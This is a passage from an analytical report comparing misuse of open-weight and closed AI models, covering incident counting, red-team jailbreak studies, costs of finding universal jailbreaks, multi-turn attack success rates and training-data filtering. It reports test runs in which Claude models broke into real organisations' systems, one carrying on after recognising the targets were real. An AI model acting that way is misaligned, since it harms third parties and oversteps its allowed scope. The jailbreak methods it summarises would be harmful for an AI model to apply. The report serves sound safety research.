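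OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

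The three models involved responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model stopped. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

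These break-ins would have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not gone looking, even though it had held the records for up to three months. Logs therefore make detection possible but not necessarily likely. Once each company looked, though, it could identify the model with certainty. Hugging Face would probably have noticed a break-in by someone's self-hosted agents just as quickly, but no other company would have had the records to identify the model.

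Neither set of break-ins is a misuse incident, because no person was using a model to attempt or commit harm. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was not available to the public, and both companies had switched off some of the protections that customers' requests go through. The cases are therefore very weak evidence of how often customers misuse closed services, but strong evidence of the damage capable models can cause without those protections. That is relevant to any open-weight model that reaches the same level of capability.

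A database that mixes accidents with misuse would still add the three break-ins to the total for closed models. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists them in one entry, as an event caused by an AI system's malfunction. There may be many more such events. According to Axios, Meta has also reported that a model broke into real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further agent incidents across the major AI companies.

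Unlike the misuse record, Anthropic's review counts both cases and total use from the same set of logs, so it gives a true rate. Accidental break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though this figure covers only one company's tests. A provider could publish the same kind of figure for misuse by reviewing a random sample of its customers' sessions.

### Deciding which kind of model a case belongs to

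Even when investigators know every model used in a case, they have to decide how to count it. The hacker in Zhuhai sent requests to DeepSeek's own service. The case is open-weight if the category depends on whether the weights are published, but it belongs with ChatGPT and Claude if the category depends on whether a company could have monitored and blocked the requests. Both classifications are reasonable, but they suit different policy questions. A government deciding whether to restrict the publication of weights should note that this hacker didn't need to download any, while one deciding whether to require hosts to monitor their customers should count the case as one that a host could have stopped.

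The choice can matter a great deal when there are few open-weight cases. If ten of the 20 open-weight cases in the invented example were hosted, moving them to a "monitored" category would change the totals from 80 and 20 to 90 and 10. This relabeling alone would reduce the ratio of cases from 0.25 to 0.11.

The Zhuhai case also involved several models, so the result depends on what is counted. Besides DeepSeek, Unit 42 found settings for Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, along with Claude Code and Codex. Counting only the main model gives one open-weight case. Counting every configured developer gives five known for open-weight models and two closed ones, although the hacker used Qwen's coding tool in only two sessions and there is no sign that Claude received any attack request. Counting only attempted misuse gives one open-weight developer and one closed one, because the hacker used DeepSeek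 to attempt attacks and OpenAI refused requests from an account it linked to the campaign.

It would be better to record the role of each model individually, with separate lines for what the attacker asked, what the model did and what happened to the victim, because a single label for the campaign leaves out most of this.

Wrappers should count under the model that answered the requests, if that model can be identified. When someone uses stolen access keys, as the activist did against European political parties, the misuse adds to the paying customers' measured use, and a rate per account would not count the misuser separately. A third-party proxy, like the one the Zhuhai hacker used to reach Claude Code and Codex, can also place many people behind one account.

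In many cases, the model will be unknown. Leaving these cases out overstates the share of whichever kind of model is easier to identify, so it is fairer to report the lowest and highest possible ratios. Suppose the invented year also had 30 cases with an unknown model. The ratio of open-weight to closed cases could be as low as 20/110, or 0.18, if all 30 were closed, and as high as 50/80, or 0.63, if all 30 were open-weight. Self-hosted models are harder to identify, so the true ratio is probably higher than the published 0.25.

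### Differences that have nothing to do with openness

Even if researchers solved all these problems and found that people misuse open-weight models twice as often per request, this would not show that publishing the weights caused the difference. Open-weight and closed models also differ in price, capability, language and age, and any of these may matter to criminals.

A hypothetical example based on price shows how this can happen. Suppose cheap models have three misuse incidents per million requests and expensive ones have one, whether or not their weights are public. If 80 per cent of open-weight requests go to cheap models, the open-weight rate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6 per million. If only 20 per cent of closed requests go to cheap models, the closed rate is 1.4. Open-weight models look almost twice as prone to misuse, even though openness has no effect in this example.

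Z.AI sold GLM-5.2 at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vercel. A hacker scanning thousands of computers might choose it for that reason alone. Part of this price effect may be an effect of openness, because publishing weights lets other companies host the model and compete, which can lower prices. Whether to remove that part from a comparison of misuse rates depends on the question, and a regulator who wants to know the full consequences of open release should leave it in.

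Capability may have the opposite effect, because closed models' greater capability could attract the most ambitious attackers but matters little to fraudsters. Comparing all closed models with all open-weight ones mixes these groups. The natural comparison for GLM-5.3 is a closed model of similar ability, with its safeguards and price also recorded.

If Chinese-speaking hackers choose DeepSeek because it works well in Chinese, or because American companies block them, the comparison also partly reflects hackers' language and location. Researchers could compare open-weight and closed use among Chinese-speaking hackers alone, but the closed-model users would then be largely people willing to use proxies or stolen accounts.

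A new model can look very safe for months after its release. New models attract a rush of ordinary use. Daily token volume for GLM-5.2 on Vercel's gateway, for example, grew about fiftyfold in its first two weeks. Criminals may need longer to adopt a model, and investigators need longer still to find and publish a case. An event outside the market can also change use suddenly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June but suspended it three days later to comply with an American export-control order, and people could not use it again until July.

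The delay also makes it easy to divide cases by usage figures from the wrong period. The Zhuhai hacker's recovered session took place in May, but Unit 42 published its findings in July. Open-weight models accounted for about 11 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in April and 62 per cent on 22 August. Dividing April's cases by late August's usage would understate the open-weight rate, relative to the closed rate, by a factor of about 13.

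Staged releases offer a better test. Z.AI sold GLM-5.3 through a service before it published the weights, so the model's openness changed while its ability and language stayed the same. Researchers with access to the service's logs could compare misuse before and after publication. But misuse on the service might fall because criminals had moved to private copies, or rise because use usually grows after a launch. The researchers would also need evidence from outside the service and a similar model whose weights stayed closed over the same months.

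### One case in several reports

The number of reported cases can also be too high, because one operation often appears in several publications. Anthropic first described the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in November 2025, then included it among the 832 banned accounts it analysed in June 2026. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) notes that some results from those accounts had already appeared in a yearly data-breach report from the telecommunications company Verizon. Adding up the cases in all three publications would count some activity more than once.

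Reports of the same case are hard to match when each company sees a different part of it. If OpenAI later includes the account it disabled in the Zhuhai case in a total of bans, readers won't be able to use that total to connect the ban to the campaign in Unit 42's report. Unit 42 also shared its findings with other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, and any of them could publish a report that uses different names for the attacker.

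Double counting probably inflates the closed total more than the open-weight total. The developer, the victim and an outside investigator can each report a closed-model case, while a self-hosted case has no developer's report. Suppose each closed-model case in the invented example appeared twice on average, and each open-weight case 1.25 times. The 80 closed reports would describe 40 cases, and the 20 open-weight reports would describe 16. With closed use four times as large and equal visibility, the open-weight rate would be 1.6 times the closed rate instead of equal to it. Researchers could avoid much of this double counting by giving every operation a shared reference number, with its dates, victims and known accounts, before adding up the reports.

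## Do red-team results show which models are misused?

Red-team testers send the same set of harmful requests to every model and see every answer, so they can calculate how often each model complies. Reports of real misuse don't allow this, because they include only the cases investigators happen to find, and the total number of harmful requests is unknown. The results show very large differences between models, including between closed ones. But hardly anyone has studied whether criminals more often misuse the models that do badly in the tests.

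### What goes into an attack success rate

Testers choose a set of harmful requests and decide how many times to try each one. A judge, usually another AI model, then scores whether the tested model complied. Changing the requests, the number of attempts or the judge can greatly change the success rate for the same model.

Two tests of Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 got different results because they used different requests. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in SaferAI's test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests. CAISI had written each of these to include a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It also gave the model ten long tasks that involved building exploits, and the model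 refused none of them. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when the request isn't openly malicious. Few criminals need to state their purpose, so the exploit result probably describes their experience better.

But ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks on average would still have about a 6 per cent chance of refusing none of the ten.

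Attackers also succeed more often when they get more attempts. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

A judge's mistakes distort the scores of well-guarded models most. Suppose a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and the judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of its refusals as compliance. The reported rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9 per cent, more than three times the true rate. For a model that complies with 80 per cent of requests, the same error rate would raise the reported rate only to 81 per cent. Using the majority vote of three such judges would lower the well-guarded model's reported rate to 2.7 per cent, if the judges made their mistakes independently.

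Franco (2026) tested two closed Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. A jailbreak counted only if at least two of three AI judges confirmed it. Panels like this reduce false alarms, but less so if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Even a correct verdict of "complied" doesn't mean the answer would help anyone, so CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. The most effective public jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers about hacking less detailed. In biology, CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer would have counted against the model.

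### Single prompts and whole conversations

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the technology company Cisco, tested how well eight open-weight models resisted attacks. The researchers sent each model 1,024 separate prompts with no follow-up. They then had an AI attacker hold conversations with the models, typically of five to ten turns, and adapt to the replies. The attacks' average success rate rose from 13 per cent with single prompts to 64 per cent in conversation.

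| Open-weight model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Z.AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Google Gemma 3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The ranking changed too, with Gemma coming fifth on single prompts but resisting attacks best in conversation. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma is also by far the smallest of the eight models. A conversation counted as a successful attack only if the attacker achieved the malicious aim, so a model too weak to do the task would have looked safe.

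Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all the models. If they divided these evenly, each model had about 62, and a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The order of Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Mistral's model and Gemma is far too wide for that. They used an old OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as both attacker and judge, and they warn of false positives and negatives. Cisco also sells security products of the kind the paper recommends.

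The test included no closed models, so it can't show whether they would have done better. Its definition of failure was also wider than misuse. A model could fail by revealing its hidden instructions, which worries a company that has built a product on the model but is of little use to most criminals.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese and American models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar figures, 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

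The American group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so this is not a comparison of open-weight with closed models. If the 8 per cent is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 per cent of requests, even if the other three refused everything. That would still be far below DeepSeek's 94 per cent, so much of the gap must come from something other than openness.

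CAISI also reported that AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their user's task. A user whose agent is diverted may lose passwords or files to an outsider. The result is weak evidence of how readily the model would help a user commit a crime.

Later DeepSeek models have done no better in outside tests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that unskilled attackers could get past the safeguards of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the subject. The subjects included weapons of mass destruction, hacking and terrorism.

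GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's July 2026 evaluation, the agency's most recent to include a full test of safeguards. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported results for the one that worked best on that model. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

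There is less evidence about the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi models. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking's ability in hacking, programming, science and mathematics. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the newer Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. The agencies gave no refusal rate. They also switched off the American models' filters to measure their full hacking skill, so the published scores compare ability, not safeguards.

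### Closed services differ by more than a hundredfold

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains how FAR.AI found its hundreds of jailbreaks in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's software generated several hundred thousand prompts about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and ran the same attacks on four closed models. FAR.AI called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one with its software.

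Finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every subject, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one for hacking alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would probably cost more than $14,000.

The hundreds of jailbreaks overstate the number of separate flaws, because the software recombined a set of known building blocks and one weakness could produce many working versions. The count also depends on the attacker. FAR.AI found that an expert could discover about ten times as many jailbreaks in some models. The dollar figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, and someone who copies a published one avoids most of it.

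UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long experts take to get past a model's safeguards. The institute's testers needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. By the time of the report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, though it expected novices to need far longer than its experts to get past the safeguards.

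Most of that improvement was limited to biology and to some companies. Davies (2025), who leads UK AISI's red team, said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that one model's biological safeguards took about five hours to break, while its safeguards against other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' spending on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

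By spring 2026, safeguards against hacking also took hours to break, at least on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak, which worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks.

UK AISI and FAR.AI got different results for the next generation, GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's own safety document confirms that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing up to the July launch, some of them within hours. FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. Both findings can be correct, because UK AISI had extensive special access that ordinary customers lack, FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the flaws before launch. A criminal with an ordinary account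 is probably closer to FAR.AI's attacker.

Models from a single company can differ almost as much as open-weight and closed models do. *BioTIER* (2026) scored 52 models on how often they refused high-risk biological requests. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest, at 5.6 per cent, and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 96.4 per cent. But two other closed Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 41.1 and 28.1 per cent. The paper attributes this to Anthropic concentrating its strongest protections on its most capable models. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) also found that safeguards varied more between providers than between open-weight and closed models.

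### Comparing models in the same condition

A model's resistance to harmful requests depends on whether the tester runs it with only its refusal training, uses it through a service that adds filters, or runs a copy whose refusals someone has removed. Many published comparisons mix these conditions. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, for example, it used the American models through online services with filters on, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers and added no filters.

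This is a realistic comparison for a criminal who can self-host a large model. But it doesn't show whether American developers are better at training a model to refuse, because their filters may have blocked many of the requests. To find that out, CAISI would need to repeat the refusal test on the American models with the filters off.

| What the attacker uses | Closed models | Open-weight models |
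|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | Customers rarely get this access, and CAISI reported no refusal rates for it | GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests; DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards failed almost completely |
| A service with filters | $58 to more than $14,000 to break in FAR.AI's test | CAISI did not test Z.AI's or DeepSeek's own services |
| A copy with refusals removed | Unavailable unless someone obtains the weights | Close to full compliance by design, though CAISI tested no such copies |

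The lack of results for hosted open-weight services is a serious gap, because some hackers are known to use those services. CAISI warns that testing them might give different results from its own tests. Z.AI or DeepSeek could add filters that make its service much safer than the downloaded model, or add none.

Testing an altered model mostly measures how well the alteration worked. Davies said in a talk that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed systems, but UK AISI reports that attacks on open-weight models took about as long as attacks on closed models with weaker defenses. A criminal who wants a model that complies can therefore choose between an altered open-weight model and a poorly guarded closed service, and may find the closed service more convenient.

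Users can remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so its resistance to public jailbreaks protects only against people who use the model as Z.AI released it. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Thousands of altered models are already available for download, so many users would not need to remove the refusals themselves.

### Why a fix reaches one kind of model and not the other

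UK AISI reports the flaws it finds to developers, and after the six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times. Such an update reaches every user at once, but it may not work. According to The Decoder, UK AISI could not verify how well OpenAI's final version performed.

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall flawed copies, but it can train its next model to resist known attacks, though some developers don't. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. DeepSeek could have tested for that weakness before release, so the failure came from its own choices and not from publishing the weights.

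A closed model's score describes the service on the day of the test. When *BioTIER* retested several models, only Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same, with 94.9 per cent in May 2026 and 95.0 per cent in July. Updates to the services or ordinary variation in the models' answers could explain the other changes. Released weights don't change, so their score stays valid for anyone who runs them unaltered, but users can alter them at any time to lower the model's resistance.

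### From test scores to real cases

No published study appears to compare models' red-team scores with how often criminals misuse each model, adjusted for how much people use it. The existing evidence is mixed and comes from matching tests to a few well-documented cases.

DeepSeek fits the idea that weak safeguards attract misuse. Its models did very badly in the tests by CAISI and by Struppek and colleagues, and outside investigators have found several groups of hackers using them. But weak safeguards are only one of several possible reasons DeepSeek is popular with Chinese hackers. Anthropic reported almost no misuse of the heavily guarded Fable and Mythos, which is weaker evidence for the same idea.

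Other Claude models are the clearest counterexample, because they do very well in *BioTIER* but appear in more of the break-ins traced by outside investigators than any other closed models. In *BioTIER*, Opus models of the 4.5 generation refused just over 90 per cent of dangerous biological requests. But the attacker in the OALABS Research case relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, and safeguards rarely interfered.

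These results measure different things, so they don't conflict. A model should clearly refuse the biological requests, while the attacker asked for help with hacking and lied about the purpose. Many steps in a break-in are also ordinary work for a security tester. Developers have put their strongest protections around biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, but most documented misuse involves code, fraud and sexual images. Even a well-designed test of biological safeguards may have almost no bearing on how often people misuse a model for phishing.

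Grok shows a similar mismatch. FAR.AI's findings don't explain the millions of sexualised images that Grok posted in January 2026, because FAR.AI tested a model's answers about weapons and hacking. Users mostly got those images by asking Grok for them in public. Counting jailbreaks would have missed the problem, since users only need a jailbreak when a model would otherwise refuse.

A popular model with strong safeguards can also be misused more often than an obscure one with weak safeguards, because the number of successful attempts depends on how many are made as well as the share that succeed. Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts with a popular closed model that complies 5 per cent of the time, and 2,000 with an obscure open-weight model that complies 95 per cent of the time. The closed model produces 5,000 successes and the open-weight one 1,900, even though the open-weight model is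 19 times as likely to comply with any one request. Red-team tests estimate only the success rate, and they do so for the testers' requests rather than the ones criminals make.

Testers and criminals also work under different conditions. UK AISI's experts may have information about a safeguard that no outsider has, and they don't have to worry that the company will ban them or call the police. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes a model that gave dangerous instructions only after the team's software had sent it thousands of prompts. A company that monitors its customers might have closed an ordinary account well before then. But criminals can use stolen accounts and spread a project over months, which a short test doesn't reproduce.

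Jailbreak disclosures are even less suitable as a count of misuse, because they record weaknesses found by people who were looking for them. "We try really hard to get the answers out," Davies told the New York Times. The number of disclosures depends on how many people test each model. Closed developers invite outside testers, and some pay for reports. There is little reason to look for jailbreaks in an open-weight model, because anyone can remove its refusals. Closed models therefore probably account for a larger share of the disclosures than of the actual weaknesses. A long list of disclosed and repaired flaws may even be a sign that a company takes safeguards seriously.

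A proper study would need test scores, incident counts and usage figures for the same models, kind of harm and months. It would also need many models, because with only the four in FAR.AI's test, the ranking by score would match the ranking by misuse rate one time in 24 by chance. *BioTIER* covers enough models, but there are too few known cases of biological misuse to compare with its scores. Hacking is more promising because investigators have traced dozens of operations. However, many of those involve several models, and the most popular models would still dominate the count.

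Providers could test the connection between red-team results and misuse more directly. When someone reports a jailbreak, the provider can search its logs for customers who had already used it, check what they obtained, and see whether they gave up after the fix. OpenAI could do this for the flaws that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek could do it on its own service for the old jailbreak that still worked on V4-Pro. The results would show how often people exploit a known weakness outside of testing.

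## Do safeguards stop misuse or move it to open-weight models?

When OpenAI fixes a jailbreak or Anthropic bans a hacker, the company's count of misuse should fall. Whether total misuse also falls depends on what blocked users do next. Some give up, some open another account, and some switch to another model, a move called displacement.

### If blocked users switch

Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that "straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore." He thinks the attacker in the OALABS Research case, who relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, could now automate as much of the work with Qwen 3.6, running locally. Criminal hacking and authorised security testing also look alike unless the provider knows who the user is and what they intend. Uren therefore expects little from stricter guardrails on the leading closed models.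 He wants governments to do more to secure their own and companies' systems, and to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

If he is right, publicly recorded misuse could fall much faster than actual misuse. Suppose people commit 800 misuse incidents a year with closed models and 200 with open-weight ones. If one in ten closed-model cases and one in 50 open-weight cases become public, the record shows 80 closed-model cases and four open-weight ones. Stricter safeguards then block half of the closed-model cases, and three-quarters of the blocked users do the same thing with an open-weight model.

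| | True cases | Public cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new safeguards | 1,000 | 84 |
| After, if three-quarters of blocked users switch | 900 | 50 |
| After, if nobody switches | 600 | 44 |

With displacement, the real number of misuse cases falls by 10 per cent, while the number published falls by 40 per cent. Open-weight models account for more than half of all real cases but only a fifth of published ones. The last two rows differ by 300 real cases but only six published ones, and ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide a difference of six.

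Some blocked users will switch to an open-weight model, but not all of them will succeed. If s is the share who switch, and q is their chance of success with the new model relative to the old one, blocking one case of misuse prevents 1 − s × q cases on average. With s at 0.75 and q at 0.6, that is 0.55. If the displacement argument is right, both s and q will rise as open-weight models become more capable and easier to use, so the same safeguard will prevent less misuse each year.

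### What switching costs

Moving to a hosted open-weight model is easy and may save money. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Ordinary customers have switched quickly, as the jump in open-weight use on Vercel's gateway showed. But if a criminal switches, the company hosting the model can still read the requests.

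Self-hosting avoids that but costs much more for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to half a byte each. That is more than 40 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each could hold. Smaller models run on one good card but do less. So a hacker turned away by a closed service will struggle to get privacy, high capability and a low bill all at once.

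Police action against malware sellers is a useful parallel because investigators have followed what the customers did afterwards. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024. It disrupted the Bumblebee malware service in May 2024, but Bumblebee was back by October. Another service returned within three months and a third within six. The password-stealing program Rhadamanthys gained the customers of rivals that police took down, until police took it down too in November 2025. The security firm Proofpoint found that criminals then had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around a replacement, and that some sellers became more careful about whom they supplied.

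These criminals did switch, and they lost something by it. But police could go after the replacement too, whereas nobody can seize every copy of an open-weight model. The customers were also committed offenders with money at stake, so they were probably much less likely to give up than someone who impulsively asks a chatbot for something illegal.

Grok's sexualised images are better evidence about casual users. Most people who requested them had evidently not bothered to run Stable Diffusion, which had been free to download since 2022. When X restricted the feature in January 2026, many of them probably gave up or moved to Grok's own app, where the new limits didn't apply. Nobody appears to have measured this. The 4chan images that Cui and colleagues collected date from 27 January onwards, after the restrictions, so they can't show whether requests on that board had risen.

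### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

A hacker loses less by switching from a closed model to an open-weight one if the open-weight model is nearly as good. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. For each, the institute found the closed model with the most similar score and counted the months between the two release dates.

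The institute used 70 short tasks. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest, while the hardest need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The institute also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

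| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall in a network because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so a real company could be considerably harder to attack.

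The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Someone who needs only those easier tasks would save money by switching. The institute used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its own costs may have differed.

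Although the lag is four months, open-weight models may not match today's best closed model in four months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out in June but matched models from February, before those jumps. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether later open-weight models would repeat them.

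UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which was the most serious result. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

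On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But the one success shows that someone with downloaded weights could have a model take over a small, poorly defended network once they had a way in.

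GLM-5.3 came closer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by late October Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model for hacking, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview, open-weight developers repeated the April jump within about five months. Epoch AI's longer lag doesn't mean the gap has widened since July, because its index and UK AISI's tasks measure different things.

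One ranking suggests a much smaller gap. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked a DeepSeek model second overall for cybersecurity and first among open-weight models, according to the South Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). The ranking doesn't measure the gap in months, and it depends on which models were included and whether their filters were on.

The two agencies tested the American models with filters off, but ordinary customers have to use them with filters on. If a closed service keeps refusing a hacker's requests, an open-weight model several months behind may be more useful to that hacker in practice. The lag therefore overstates what the hacker loses by switching.

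### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

Removing dangerous material from training data is one of the few safeguards that someone who downloads a model can't simply switch off. Moonshot tried this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured the result. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

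It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's standard protections on. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

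The filter reduced the score by 9.5 points, but the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor. Even after filtering, the gain in hacking ability from general training was therefore about five times as large as the filter's reduction. That reduction is also uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the test may have had only 21 tasks. If so, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be chance.

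The filter's effect is probably modest. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the filter presumably did not remove what K3 had already learned. Building an exploit also takes the same skills as finding and fixing ordinary bugs, and Moonshot wanted the model to keep those skills. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where a developer can remove specialised knowledge that most customers never need.

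A safeguard can survive a download and still have little effect. Moonshot's filter is harder to remove than refusal training, but its effect was small. Refusal training can have a large effect until someone removes it. A user could also supply the missing security material and retrain the model, though on this test they could expect to recover at most about the 9.5 points.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot has published the weights on Hugging Face. Outsiders can now test the filtered model, but they can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version.

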